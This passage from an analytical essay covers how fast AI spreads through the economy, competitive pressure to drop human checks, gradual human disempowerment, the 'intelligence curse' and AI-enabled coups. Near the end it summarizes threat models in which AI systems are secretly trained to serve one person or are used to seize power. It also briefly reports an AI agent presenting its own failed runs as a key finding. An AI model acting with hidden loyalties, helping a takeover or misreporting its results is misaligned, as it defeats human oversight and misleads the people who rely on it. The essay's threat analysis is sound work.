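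The guide's main text says the reasoning would apply even if AI began to improve itself, and only the footnote concedes that self-improvement would make the reasoning more likely to be wrong. Narayanan stated the exception more openly in a July 2026 keynote at ICML. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) calls the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity," such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but isn't "losing sleep over it," and he argues that no lab milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work.

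On November 10, 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleague Rishi Bommasani announced a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In their founding statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they predict that human and organizational change will limit the pace of transformation more than AI capabilities will. They reject the belief that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. They also criticize people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want only to protect them.

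When STABL's founders find a bottleneck, they ask how to ease it. If clinical trials hold up new drugs, for example, they want to know how to make trials faster. So even the leading defenders of the view that AI will spread slowly don't think its pace is fixed, and they hope people will deliberately speed it up in some places. That would bring AI's benefits sooner, but it could also leave people less time to respond to a loss of influence.

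### Price

Price is the barrier to adoption that AI progress most clearly lowers. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year (summarized in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for four hundredths of a cent.

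If the price of a given level of AI performance fell steadily by 13-fold a year, a task on which AI costs a hundred times what the result is worth would become affordable in under two years. In practice the decline slows, from 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year. It also finds that running benchmarks on the leading models has not become cheaper, presumably because those models are larger and reason for longer.

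The price of a new ability therefore falls fastest soon after it appears, but the most advanced models are still expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, lists Anthropic's leading model at $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output, considerably less than its predecessor. Even so, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that many tasks don't justify its price.

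Cheaper AI does not reduce the cost of having people check its work. Suppose an insurer pays $2 to have AI assess a claim and $20 to have an employee check the assessment. A 13-fold fall in the price of the AI cuts the total from $22 to about $20.15, or by 8 percent. Almost all of the remaining cost is the employee's time, so the only large saving left is to stop checking. Falling prices may therefore encourage delegation more than one would expect from the size of the AI bill.

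### Integration and tacit knowledge

Older software often needed a programmer to connect it to a company's databases. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra can use a company's existing programs, for example to fill out online forms and update customer records. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6 percent at roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can operate ordinary software makes some integration work unnecessary, but at this level of reliability a company would still need someone to watch for failures.

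AI that writes code can build many of the remaining software connections. But a manager still has to decide which records an AI agent may open, how much money it may spend and who answers for its mistakes. Organizations that share a system, as airlines and airports share air traffic control, also have to agree on a replacement.

Tacit knowledge may be harder to capture. In principle, AI could interview employees, watch them work and write down what they know. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that when Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's jobs, the models did worse on tasks that involved judgment or picking up patterns from examples. Given many examples of Epoch's graphic style, Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The model missed what the examples had in common, which suggests that documenting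 tacit knowledge won't always be enough. Employees who expect AI to replace them also have a reason to keep what they know to themselves.

### Reliability and trust

In Epoch's October 2026 test, the two best models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 percent of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees' work. Hong and colleagues count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if a person had submitted it. Hong tested six models in November for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), and none met the employee standard. Adoption of AI for work like this is slow partly because of what AI can't yet do, which counts against treating adoption as the limiting factor everywhere.

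Better AI can lower the barrier to adoption by making fewer mistakes, and uptake may then rise suddenly. Epoch removed basic chart-making from its test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. An AI research group is unusually willing to adopt AI, but reliability matters elsewhere too. If a job has 20 steps, mistakes are independent, and any mistake ruins the job, then raising the success rate per step from 95 to 99 percent increases the share of jobs done correctly from 36 to 82 percent.

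The mistakes that more capable AI still makes may be harder to catch. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, but notes that most jobs involve much else. He writes that its weaknesses are no longer about simple errors. Hong and colleagues describe a subtler mistake by GPT-6 Astra, which ran a pilot experiment with too small a token budget, so 22 percent of runs could not return an answer. It then treated those failures as a key finding about the models it was evaluating. A reviewer without expertise in such experiments could easily have believed it.

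People's trust in AI depends only loosely on its reliability. In July 2025, after an untested update, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Alexander points out that millions of people kept asking it factual questions once it returned. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues say that self-driving cars have a better safety record than human drivers but still meet resistance.

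### Law, physical trials and political consent

AI can already help companies and agencies with legal paperwork. The newsletter Everyday AI reports that OpenAI and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tested coding agents on the environmental reviews that US law requires for many federal projects. The agents saved one to five hours per subsection, or roughly 15 percent of drafting time. Better agents may save more, but a faster draft doesn't shorten a public comment period or a lawsuit. If every applicant can file more and longer documents, approval could take longer.

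Physical trials raise the separate questions of how much experience an AI system needs in order to learn and how much evidence other people need before relying on the result. Alexander addresses the first question in response to Narayanan and Kapoor, who infer a speed limit from the two decades that self-driving cars took. Alexander notes that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel, and concludes that the cars progressed slowly because they learned inefficiently, which future AI could improve on.

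Making AI better at learning doesn't reduce the amount of evidence other people need. To be 95 percent confident that a drug causes a particular side effect in fewer than one patient in 1,000, researchers have to observe about 3,000 patients without seeing a case. If the effect takes two years to appear, they have to wait two years. A more capable AI system could pick better drugs, so that fewer trials failed, but it couldn't reduce the number of patients or the waiting time unless regulators accepted another kind of evidence. Kapoor and colleagues ask what barriers there are to testing drugs by computer simulation. Someone would first have to show that the simulations predict what happens in patients. Most office work requires no comparable trial, so this barrier limits AI adoption in only a fairly small part of the economy.

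Political opposition seems the barrier most likely to grow as AI becomes more capable. Narayanan warned researchers at ICML that if they accepted that AI will do much of their work and set no clear boundaries, the political backlash against AI would grow. AI that could replace lawyers, doctors and civil servants would threaten people who are well placed to organize against it. It would also offer voters cheaper legal advice and medical care, so the net effect could be either more opposition or less.

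### Recursive self-improvement as the exception

Alexander says recursive self-improvement is the biggest disagreement between the two camps. His group expected it to begin within two to ten years of 2025 and to produce AI so capable that estimates of what AI can't do would become irrelevant. AI companies face little regulation and are skilled at using their own models, so the usual barriers to adoption hardly slow them. Alexander argues that once these companies had superintelligence, they could use it to lower barriers elsewhere, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

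In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI research to be automated gradually, with no single moment at which self-improvement arrives. Alexander agrees, and his group's forecasts have no discontinuities, since an exponential curve is smooth however steep it becomes. Narayanan's exception for a "discontinuity" therefore looks too narrow, because smooth progress could also be too fast for institutions to keep up with.

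*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 on the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. Researchers who had worked on the original papers reviewed the agent's two papers and scored them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

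The agents handled the engineering well. They repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments almost without help, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. Their research judgment was poor, however. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned ambitious ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in much the same ways.

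An AI reviewer read successive drafts, never recommended accepting one, and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of rethinking the research. Kirgis and colleagues note that a reliable AI reviewer could help developers train better AI researchers quickly. But both papers were bad, so the experiment couldn't show whether this reviewer would have recognized a good one.

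Two papers are a very small sample. The human reviewers knew that AI had written the work, had already answered the same questions in their own way, and were coauthors of the study. Narayanan and Kapoor, who have a public stake in the answer, were also coauthors. But bias can't explain everything, since both agents also exceeded the conference's page limit.

By November, Mowshowitz was reporting that Fable 5.2 had solved two open problems in theoretical physics and that Mollick had used it to do interesting and useful original academic research. The physics results are compatible with the rejection of the agents' papers, because someone had already posed the physics problems, whereas the agents in the experiment had to decide what to test and when to give up. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. Epoch's October test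 fits this pattern, since the models proposed promising research directions but struggled to design workable experiments. Mollick's research is harder to fit into it. Anthropic has released several stronger models since Opus 4.8, so the rejections may no longer represent what the best AI can do. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models.

Recursive self-improvement may not require good conference papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving a measurable score. Agents have already beaten human experts at some tasks with a measurable score, such as making small language models train more efficiently. If such tasks make up enough of AI development, self-improvement could speed up while experts still reject the papers agents write. Prices would probably fall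 faster and reliability would improve, but a drug trial would still need its 3,000 patients, and a legislature would still have to vote.

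## How competition pushes organizations to hand over work and decisions

An organization with good reasons to adopt AI slowly may still hurry if its rivals adopt it quickly. Kulveit and colleagues describe four economic pressures that they expect to move firms toward AI: competition, the ease of copying AI labor, lighter regulation of AI than of workers, and a decline in investment in human skills before automation arrives.

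### One firm under four pressures

A hypothetical distributor of plumbing parts employs 20 buyers, who decide what to order, how much and from whom. It starts by having an AI system draft the orders. A buyer reads each draft before sending it, so the buyers work faster but still make every decision.

Then a rival lets its AI place orders by itself, day and night, within minutes of a price change, and undercuts the distributor's prices by 2 percent. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to become better and faster than people at decisions like these, and firms that insist on strict human oversight to fall behind. The distributor could accept a lower margin or compete on service, but it lets its AI send any order under $5,000 without human review and raises the limit every year.

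Next the distributor opens a second warehouse. A new buyer needs years to learn the trade, but the company can run another copy of its AI for the price of the computing. Kulveit and colleagues think investors will favor firms that can grow this way. Companies are also trying to make more human skills copyable. Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, describe a "quiet gold rush" to record how people in many occupations do their work so that AI can learn from it. They say Meta studies its own employees for this purpose. They would rather see such records used to build AI that shows its steps and works alongside people.

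Hiring people to do the new warehouse's purchasing would bring costs that software doesn't. An American employer's share of payroll tax is 7.65 percent of most wages, or $4,590 on a salary of $60,000, and employers must also follow rules on minimum pay and workplace safety. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI, by contrast, operates in a "regulatory vacuum." That is roughly right for a purchasing department but too strong for medicine or driving, where safety rules and licensing can restrict AI more than they restrict a qualified person.

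By now nobody expects the distributor to need many buyers in ten years, so it stops taking trainees, and young people choose other careers. Unlike the other pressures, this one can act before AI is good enough to do the job, and it makes automation harder to avoid later. As the older buyers retire, the remaining staff still approve the largest orders but could no longer explain why an order was wrong.

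The distributor could have stopped at several points by freezing the $5,000 limit, having its buyers place a tenth of all orders themselves to stay in practice, or continuing to train two people a year. Each of these costs money, and a manager who is losing customers will question whether it is worth the expense.

### When a check pays for itself

A simple calculation shows how the manager might answer. Checking an order saves the firm money if

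p × r × s × L > c

Here p is the chance the AI has made a mistake, r is the chance the reviewer catches it, L is the total loss from an uncaught mistake, s is the share of that loss that falls on the firm, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a mistake costs $2,000 and a check costs $5.

| Situation | p | r | s | Expected saving per check | Does a $5 check pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 50% | 100% | $20 | Yes |
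| Better AI | 0.2% | 50% | 100% | $2 | No |
| Reviewers have lost their skill | 2% | 10% | 100% | $4 | No |
| Other people bear most of the loss | 2% | 50% | 20% | $4 | No |

A check can come to cost a firm more than it saves for three different reasons. AI may have improved enough that the firm is right to drop the check. Reviewers may have lost their skill because the firm didn't train them. Or customers or suppliers may bear the losses from mistakes, in which case the firm saves money at their expense by dropping the check. A long delay before mistakes come to light has a similar effect to this third case, because a manager who expects to have changed jobs by then has little reason to count the loss.

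A firm with comfortable profits can afford some checks that cost more than they save, but strong competition removes that freedom. The firm could still check a random one in 20 orders instead of all of them. This would cost 25 cents per order and could reveal a rise in the error rate, but the other 19 orders would go out on the AI's decision alone.

### Turning profits into political influence

Kulveit and colleagues describe a loop in which a company gets richer by replacing people with AI and uses the money to influence policy and public opinion. Looser rules and more public support then let it replace more people. If a law required a person to approve every large order, for example, the distributor and its rivals might fund a trade association to campaign against it. Politicians could side with the companies even without lobbying, because they want industries that make their constituents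 prosperous to do well. In the formula D = q × a × d, this spending could raise adoption (a) and delegation (d) without any improvement in what AI can do (q).

Their main precedent is the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to shape laws and attitudes. They also point out that companies with heavy investments in frontier AI own most of the largest social media sites. They doubt that people can safely use one part of society to correct another. For example, citizens might ask the state to protect them from manipulative AI-made media, but a government that decides what people may publish is harder to hold to account.

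The loop is plausible, but the evidence that it already operates in AI is thin. The tobacco companies delayed regulation for a long time but then lost much of the fight. Businesses also disagree about rules. Licensed professions and companies with approved products often benefit from rules that keep newcomers out, and unions push against employers. The EU justified postponing its high-risk AI rules partly by the burden on companies, which fits the loop but doesn't show that AI profits paid for the change. Better evidence would be that, across industries, the firms that replaced the most staff also spent the most on lobbying and then won the largest exemptions.

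### An old problem with a known cure

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that races to the bottom are common in industrial history and that governments know how to end them. They list fire safety in American garment factories, food and worker safety in meatpacking, and the early steamboat, mining and aviation industries. Companies in these industries could save money on safety because other people paid for the accidents, and customers and workers had trouble judging the danger. Inspections, liability and labeling made the companies bear the cost, which removed the advantage of carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI races to stay within particular sectors, where sector-specific rules can deal with them. They also think poorly controlled AI will make too many mistakes to be good business, so market forces will do much to discourage companies from using it.

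They extend the argument to competition between countries, leaving military AI aside. A government that allows unsafe AI in its hospitals mainly harms its own patients, so it has no obvious reason to race. They note that nuclear weapons set off an arms race but nuclear power did not. Kulveit and colleagues fear instead that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the countries whose people have the least influence will have the strongest economies. The comparison with nuclear power is convincing for accidents, which governments usually want to avoid, but less so for a loss of public influence, which some governments would welcome.

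Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that requiring a person to approve every AI action usually fails, because the person starts approving actions without properly checking them or a less careful competitor takes the business. They prefer audits, continuous monitoring, automatic cut-offs and tight limits on what an AI system may access. These methods could make AI much safer, but most individual decisions would still stand without a human check, so d would be high even in a well-run company. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the people who set the limits and can switch the system off remain in charge. That answer is reasonable as long as those people understand the work well enough to know when to intervene.

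### Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and Uber

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example of the market rewarding safety is their 2025 comparison of four self-driving car companies. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution and the best safety record, led the market. Cruise, which had expanded more aggressively and had worse results, was closing. Uber had sold its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax safety culture. They think safety helped cause these outcomes. Critics often accused Tesla of using its customers as test drivers, and Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much Tesla's approach would hurt the company.

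By late 2026 Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). By the company's figures, its cars had 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred its driverless cars from freeways after three of them entered an active construction closure near Burlingame and another tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt. Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in all its markets, for the second time that year, but kept operating on ordinary streets.

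The ban supports Narayanan and Kapoor's account of regulation. Mistakes on a road are easy to see, and a driver filmed one of Waymo's, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The regulator acted within a week of the construction-site incident, and the company lost business before anyone was injured.

Uber now profits from the work of Waymo, a more careful company, by dispatching Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta. Herger (2026), citing Bloomberg in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, puts the fleets in the two cities at more than 500 vehicles in total.

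Tesla fits the pattern less well. In July it announced that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 miles without supervision and without a "notable" incident (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). American drivers average roughly one death per 80 million miles, so 380,000 miles is far too short a distance to judge the robotaxis' rate of fatal crashes. Tesla's purpose-built taxi, the Cybercab, then had eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). That is less alarming than it sounds, because the four crashes during driverless service happened at about 8 kilometers an hour or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver on board (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

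Tesla has also faced lawsuits over its older driver-assistance systems, which require a person to supervise the car. In 2026 it settled one over a fatal crash involving Full Self-Driving (Claims Journal, *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving*, 2026) and another over a car that hit a parked fire truck with Autopilot engaged (Lambert, *Tesla settles fatal Autopilot fire truck lawsuit, avoiding jury trial*, 2026). In October a federal appeals court ruled that buyers of its self-driving package can't sue as a class, which makes a very large payout less likely. Ehsan (2026), in *Tesla Just Won in Court*, still puts the company's valuation at a trillion dollars. So far, a more aggressive approach has cost Tesla some money and perhaps delayed it, but hasn't driven it out of the market.

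Four companies are too few to establish that caution caused Waymo's success. Waymo also started early and had a very rich parent, Google's owner Alphabet, which could fund a slow approach. Uber's self-driving unit was losing a lot of money when Uber sold it. More importantly for gradual disempowerment, Waymo was still competing to remove the driver, and the market rewarded it for delegating driving well. Competition on safety can protect passengers and pedestrians while reducing the number of people needed to run the transport system.

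### Who notices mistakes, and who pays

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a counterexample to their own argument. Social media companies use AI to choose what each user sees, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely more on AI recommendations. Critics blame these systems for many social harms, but neither market pressure nor regulation has done much about them. Narayanan and Kapoor say this differs from the case of cars because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. When a car crashes, investigators can often trace the cause, and the maker's reputation suffers at once. Transport has also had more than a century to develop safety standards.

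Two conditions therefore seem to decide whether competition punishes bad delegation: how soon mistakes become visible, and whether the firm that made them pays.

| | The firm pays | Other people mostly pay |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes show early | Robotaxi crashes, poor customer service | Wrongly refused insurance claims |
| Mistakes show late | Defects in car design | Harm from social media feeds |

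Competition corrects careless firms best when mistakes show early and the firm pays for them. If an insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the patient learns of it quickly, but the insurer keeps the money unless the patient appeals. When harm is slow and falls on others, as it did with tobacco, a firm can profit from careless delegation for years. Liability and inspection can move an activity from one part of the table to another, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but someone must be able to trace the harm to its cause. This can be difficult even for cars. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, found the crashes in federal filings so heavily redacted that it is unclear how much the public can learn from them.

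The loss of human influence is one of the slow harms that fall on others. No single firm's decision to stop training buyers does measurable damage to democracy or to workers' bargaining power, and a firm that did cause such damage would suffer almost none of it. Narayanan and Kapoor's remedy could work here only if governments treated lost influence as a harm in its own right and found a way to measure it.

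### Companies that brought people back

Several companies have found that they delegated too much. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, had relied on an AI chatbot to cut the cost of customer service. In 2025 it began recruiting human agents again, and its chief executive acknowledged that the cost-cutting had gone too far (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants...*). Klarna changed course fairly quickly because customers notice poor service immediately and it risked losing them.

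Ford's mistake took longer to show because design defects can take years to lead to recalls. Charles Poon, a Ford vice president, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that introducing AI and adjusting its design requirements would produce high-quality cars, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Ford Rehires 350 Engineers After Finding AI Alone Wasn't Enough*. By mid-2024, recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year. Over three years it hired about 350 veteran engineers. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers* that they run weekly design reviews, train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that don't work well. In June 2026 Ford ranked first among mainstream brands in a survey of new-car quality, up from tenth the year before.

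In Rogelberg's account, Ford added veterans, some of them from its suppliers, and kept its AI, including more than 1,000 cameras that inspect assembly work in 33 plants. Many retellings simplify this into a story of a company that fired its engineers, replaced them with AI and then begged them to return.

It is hard to tell how common reversals are. The testing company SHL surveyed 2,036 employed adults in the United States and Britain, and SmarterArticles' *Rehired by the Machine That Fired You* (2026) reports that 19.1 percent of the American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. That share of the American workforce would be about 30 million people, which is incompatible with the Census Bureau's finding that nearly all businesses saw no effect of AI on employment over six months. The headline of *‘AI rebounding’* (Hong, 2026) gives the figure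 as a share of workers whom AI had replaced, which is more believable but isn't what the survey measured. Bussewitz notes that companies don't always publicize reversals, so counts based on announcements probably miss many.

When a company reverses an AI layoff, workers don't always get back what they had. In SHL's survey, about half of those asked back wanted a substantial raise, and 42 percent wanted written guarantees of job security. This is implicit alignment on a small scale, since an employer that needs people again has to offer them something. But the research firm Forrester expects companies to reverse half of their AI layoffs quietly, by hiring abroad or at lower pay (Stan, 2026, *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*). These companies would depend on human work again, but the people who lost their jobs might gain little.

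These cases support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that badly controlled AI is bad business. They also show that competition and the hope of savings can push firms to delegate before AI is good enough. Klarna and Ford had already adopted AI and were limited by what it could do, so better AI could undo their reversals. An analyst Bussewitz interviewed says companies often overlook work outside the formal job description, such as building trust within a team. That kind of work may protect some jobs for longer.

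A company can reverse course only if it can still find people who know the work. Ford could hire its 350 veterans because car companies and their suppliers had spent decades training them. Ten years after taking its last trainee, the plumbing distributor would have no trained people to hire. But investment in people does not inevitably fall when a company adopts AI. IBM has an AI agent that answers 94 percent of its employees' personnel questions, yet *The Work AI Handed Back* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that the company is tripling its hiring of graduates.

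## Adoption by a few powerful institutions versus the whole economy

Surveys of AI adoption count firms or workers, but a few institutions have much more influence than the rest. A defense ministry, a central bank or a leading AI company makes decisions that affect millions of people who work elsewhere. If some of these institutions handed their decisions to AI, people could lose a great deal of influence while most workplaces carried on as before.

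### Weighting institutions by influence

The formula D = q × a × d gives the share of one function's work that AI decides. For a whole society, multiply each institution's result by w, its share of total influence, and add up the products:

D = w₁q₁a₁d₁ + w₂q₂a₂d₂ + …

Suppose every institution starts with the invented values from the benefits office, q = 0.6, a = 0.3 and d = 0.1. Because the shares add up to 1, D is then 0.018 however influence is distributed. The table compares a general increase in uptake with an increase in pivotal institutions alone, while AI capability (q) stays the same.

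| Change | D | Multiple of starting value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | 1 |
| Every institution doubles both a and d | 0.072 | 4 |
| Institutions with 10% of influence reach a = 0.9 and d = 0.5 | 0.043 | 2.4 |
| Institutions with 50% of influence reach a = 0.9 and d = 0.5 | 0.144 | 8 |

In the last row, AI decides 27 percent of the work in the pivotal institutions and only 1.8 percent everywhere else. An employment survey would hardly detect the higher share in the pivotal institutions, because if they employed 2 percent of all workers, the share of work that AI decides, weighted by employment, would rise only from 1.8 to 2.3 percent.

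The result depends heavily on w, which nobody knows how to measure. Decisions within an institution also differ in importance. An army could let AI order all its spare parts and schedule all its cooks, which would give it a high D, while officers still made every decision about using force. A better calculation would weight individual decisions, but that would need more data.

The influence shares may also change as AI spreads. A general who depends on 100,000 soldiers to carry out orders has less actual power than formal authority, because the soldiers may refuse. If machines take over the soldiers' work, the army's leaders gain influence and the people who could have refused lose it. Increasing the pivotal institutions' share in the example from 50 to 70 percent would raise D from 0.144 to 0.194 without any further adoption. The case for worrying about a few institutions therefore depends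 on how much they need other people.

### What states have needed from their citizens

Kulveit and colleagues take much of their account of the state from the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that governments became more responsive because they relied on their populations. A ruler who wanted a strong economy and a motivated army had reasons to build schools and extend political rights. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan, which became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments invested in education and the rule of law.

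Taxes gave citizens a more specific kind of leverage, which *The Political Resource Curse* (Wiens, Poast and Clark, 2014) describes as a bargain. Some taxpayers can move their business abroad or hide it from the tax office, so a government that depends on their taxes has to promise policies they like. They have little reason to believe a ruler who can break the promise next year, but institutions that let citizens hold the ruler to account make the promise credible.

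Being needed doesn't guarantee people a say in government. The Soviet Union needed enormous numbers of workers and soldiers and gave them very little political power. But even there the government had to keep its police and army on its side. Individual soldiers or police officers may refuse an order, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government that antagonizes its security forces, or the part of the population they come from, also risks a coup or finding that nobody will defend it. Civil servants have less power to refuse, but they do use their own judgment when they apply a rule to a particular person.

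AI could weaken both restraints without spreading through the rest of the economy, because a government can automate its own offices and forces. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to be motivated by rivalry with other states, cheaper and faster administration, and control. An AI official that works as intended doesn't take bribes, build a following or object on grounds of conscience. The wish for control could therefore lead a government to adopt AI even if it was no better or cheaper than people.

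Taxes are different, because as long as people produce most of the output, a government still depends on them for revenue even if it buys software for itself. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and coauthor of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, described a similar restraint in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. He said that people's need to travel to work and manage their own affairs without constantly asking permission has protected their freedom of movement. He fears that if 30 or 40 percent of people had no job to go to, they would have so much time for protest that governments would suppress it. But unemployment on that scale would require AI to have spread very widely. The argument that adoption by a few institutions is enough is therefore much stronger for armies, police and officials than for taxes and work.

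### The intelligence curse

In their essay series The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine (2025) compare a future with very capable AI to life in countries that depend on oil or minerals. They argue that powerful organizations care about ordinary people for two reasons. People bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and they can threaten an organization's hold on power, by voting or rebelling. Once AI supplies the money, the first reason disappears. A government would gain nothing financially from educating its citizens, just as a government that lives on oil needs to train only enough people to extract the oil. Drago and Laine call this loss of incentive the intelligence curse.

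One answer to the objection that some jobs will always need people is that, although most parents may well want a human teacher, their preference doesn't give a government a reason to pay for schools.

Drago and Laine think the curse would be worse with AI than with oil. Oil runs out, so its owners have some incentive to develop other industries, while AI keeps improving. An oil state also needs people to run its army and ministries. They suggest watching where governments get their revenue. Corporate taxes made up 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30 percent of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75 percent. If rich countries came to rely on taxes from AI companies as heavily as Norway and Saudi Arabia rely on oil, that would be a sign that the curse had begun. Most are a long way from that, which suggests that citizens still have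 most of their leverage as taxpayers.

Even among autocracies, oil has led to very different results. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute such differences to how much a regime fears revolt. Oman's ruler faced a credible threat of revolt and provided public services to win support.

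Drago and Laine doubt that this would work against a government with advanced AI, which could detect most threats early and use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising. A regime that had bought off its people could also return to repression later. And although Omanis got clinics and schools, they didn't get much control over their government, which is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment than to an escape from it.

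### What oil states show

Political scientists disagree about whether oil harms democracy. The modern statistical debate, which includes hundreds of studies, began with *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001). That paper tested three possible explanations for the link, including a "rentier effect" that works through taxes and spending.

Wiens and colleagues used data on 166 countries from 1816 to 2006 to estimate how likely a country was to be a democracy in a given year, based on whether it had been one the year before and how large its resource income was relative to its economy. Greater dependence on resource income made an autocracy less likely to become a democracy, and this effect built up over time. It had no appreciable effect on whether an existing democracy survived. Their explanation is that Canada, Norway and the United States had working democratic institutions before they discovered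 their largest reserves, so citizens could already monitor how the government used the money.

This is encouraging for today's democracies, though the data include only 72 changes from democracy to autocracy, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Drago and Laine accept the general point and treat Norway as proof that good institutions can break the curse. Norway's oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. But Drago and Laine doubt that many countries are governed well enough to copy Norway.

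Smith and Waldner, however, argue in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that the political curse is mostly limited to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears from the data after a correction for survivorship bias. Indonesia and Mexico both produced a lot of oil and became democracies around 2000. In some places, oil money may even have helped new democracies last. If oil revenue doesn't reliably free governments from their citizens, some of the main historical evidence for the intelligence curse is weaker than it looks.

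In Iran, the most instructive case, oil money did not make up for the Shah's lack of supporters. Hossein Mahdavy's 1970 essay on the country introduced the idea of the rentier state, and nine years later a revolution overthrew the Shah. Smith and Waldner cite the sociologist Theda Skocpol's explanation that he had not ruled in alliance with any independent social class. Strikes by oil workers cut off much of the revenue in late 1978, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral.

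The Shah's government still depended on people to pump the oil and serve in the army. A government whose oil fields and army ran on AI would not have faced either the strike or the declaration of neutrality. The reassuring statistics about democracies may not carry over to AI either, because oil gave governments another source of money but left their judges, auditors, soldiers and civil servants in place. The statistics show that democracies can cope with a change in revenue, but not what happens if the people who operate the checks on government lose their jobs at the same time.

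### AI-enabled coups

Drago and Laine describe a drift in incentives that nobody has to intend. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about people who deliberately use AI to seize power. In the past, anyone who wanted to take over a country needed help from many others, and those others could refuse. AI that could do the work of soldiers, officials and strategists would remove that obstacle. Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which this could happen:

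- *Open loyalty to a leader.* A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that follow the leader's orders, even illegal ones.
- *Secret loyalty.* Someone at an AI company could train systems to serve that person covertly. Armies and ministries would then install the systems without knowing whom they served.
- *Exclusive access.* A few people at a company or in a government could keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan a takeover, develop weapons or break into military networks.

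Davidson and colleagues point out that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when they could keep other forces from intervening. A coup that relies on AI likewise doesn't require shops, schools or law firms to adopt it. In the weighted model, a and d increase in these scenarios in a very small number of institutions with very large shares of influence.

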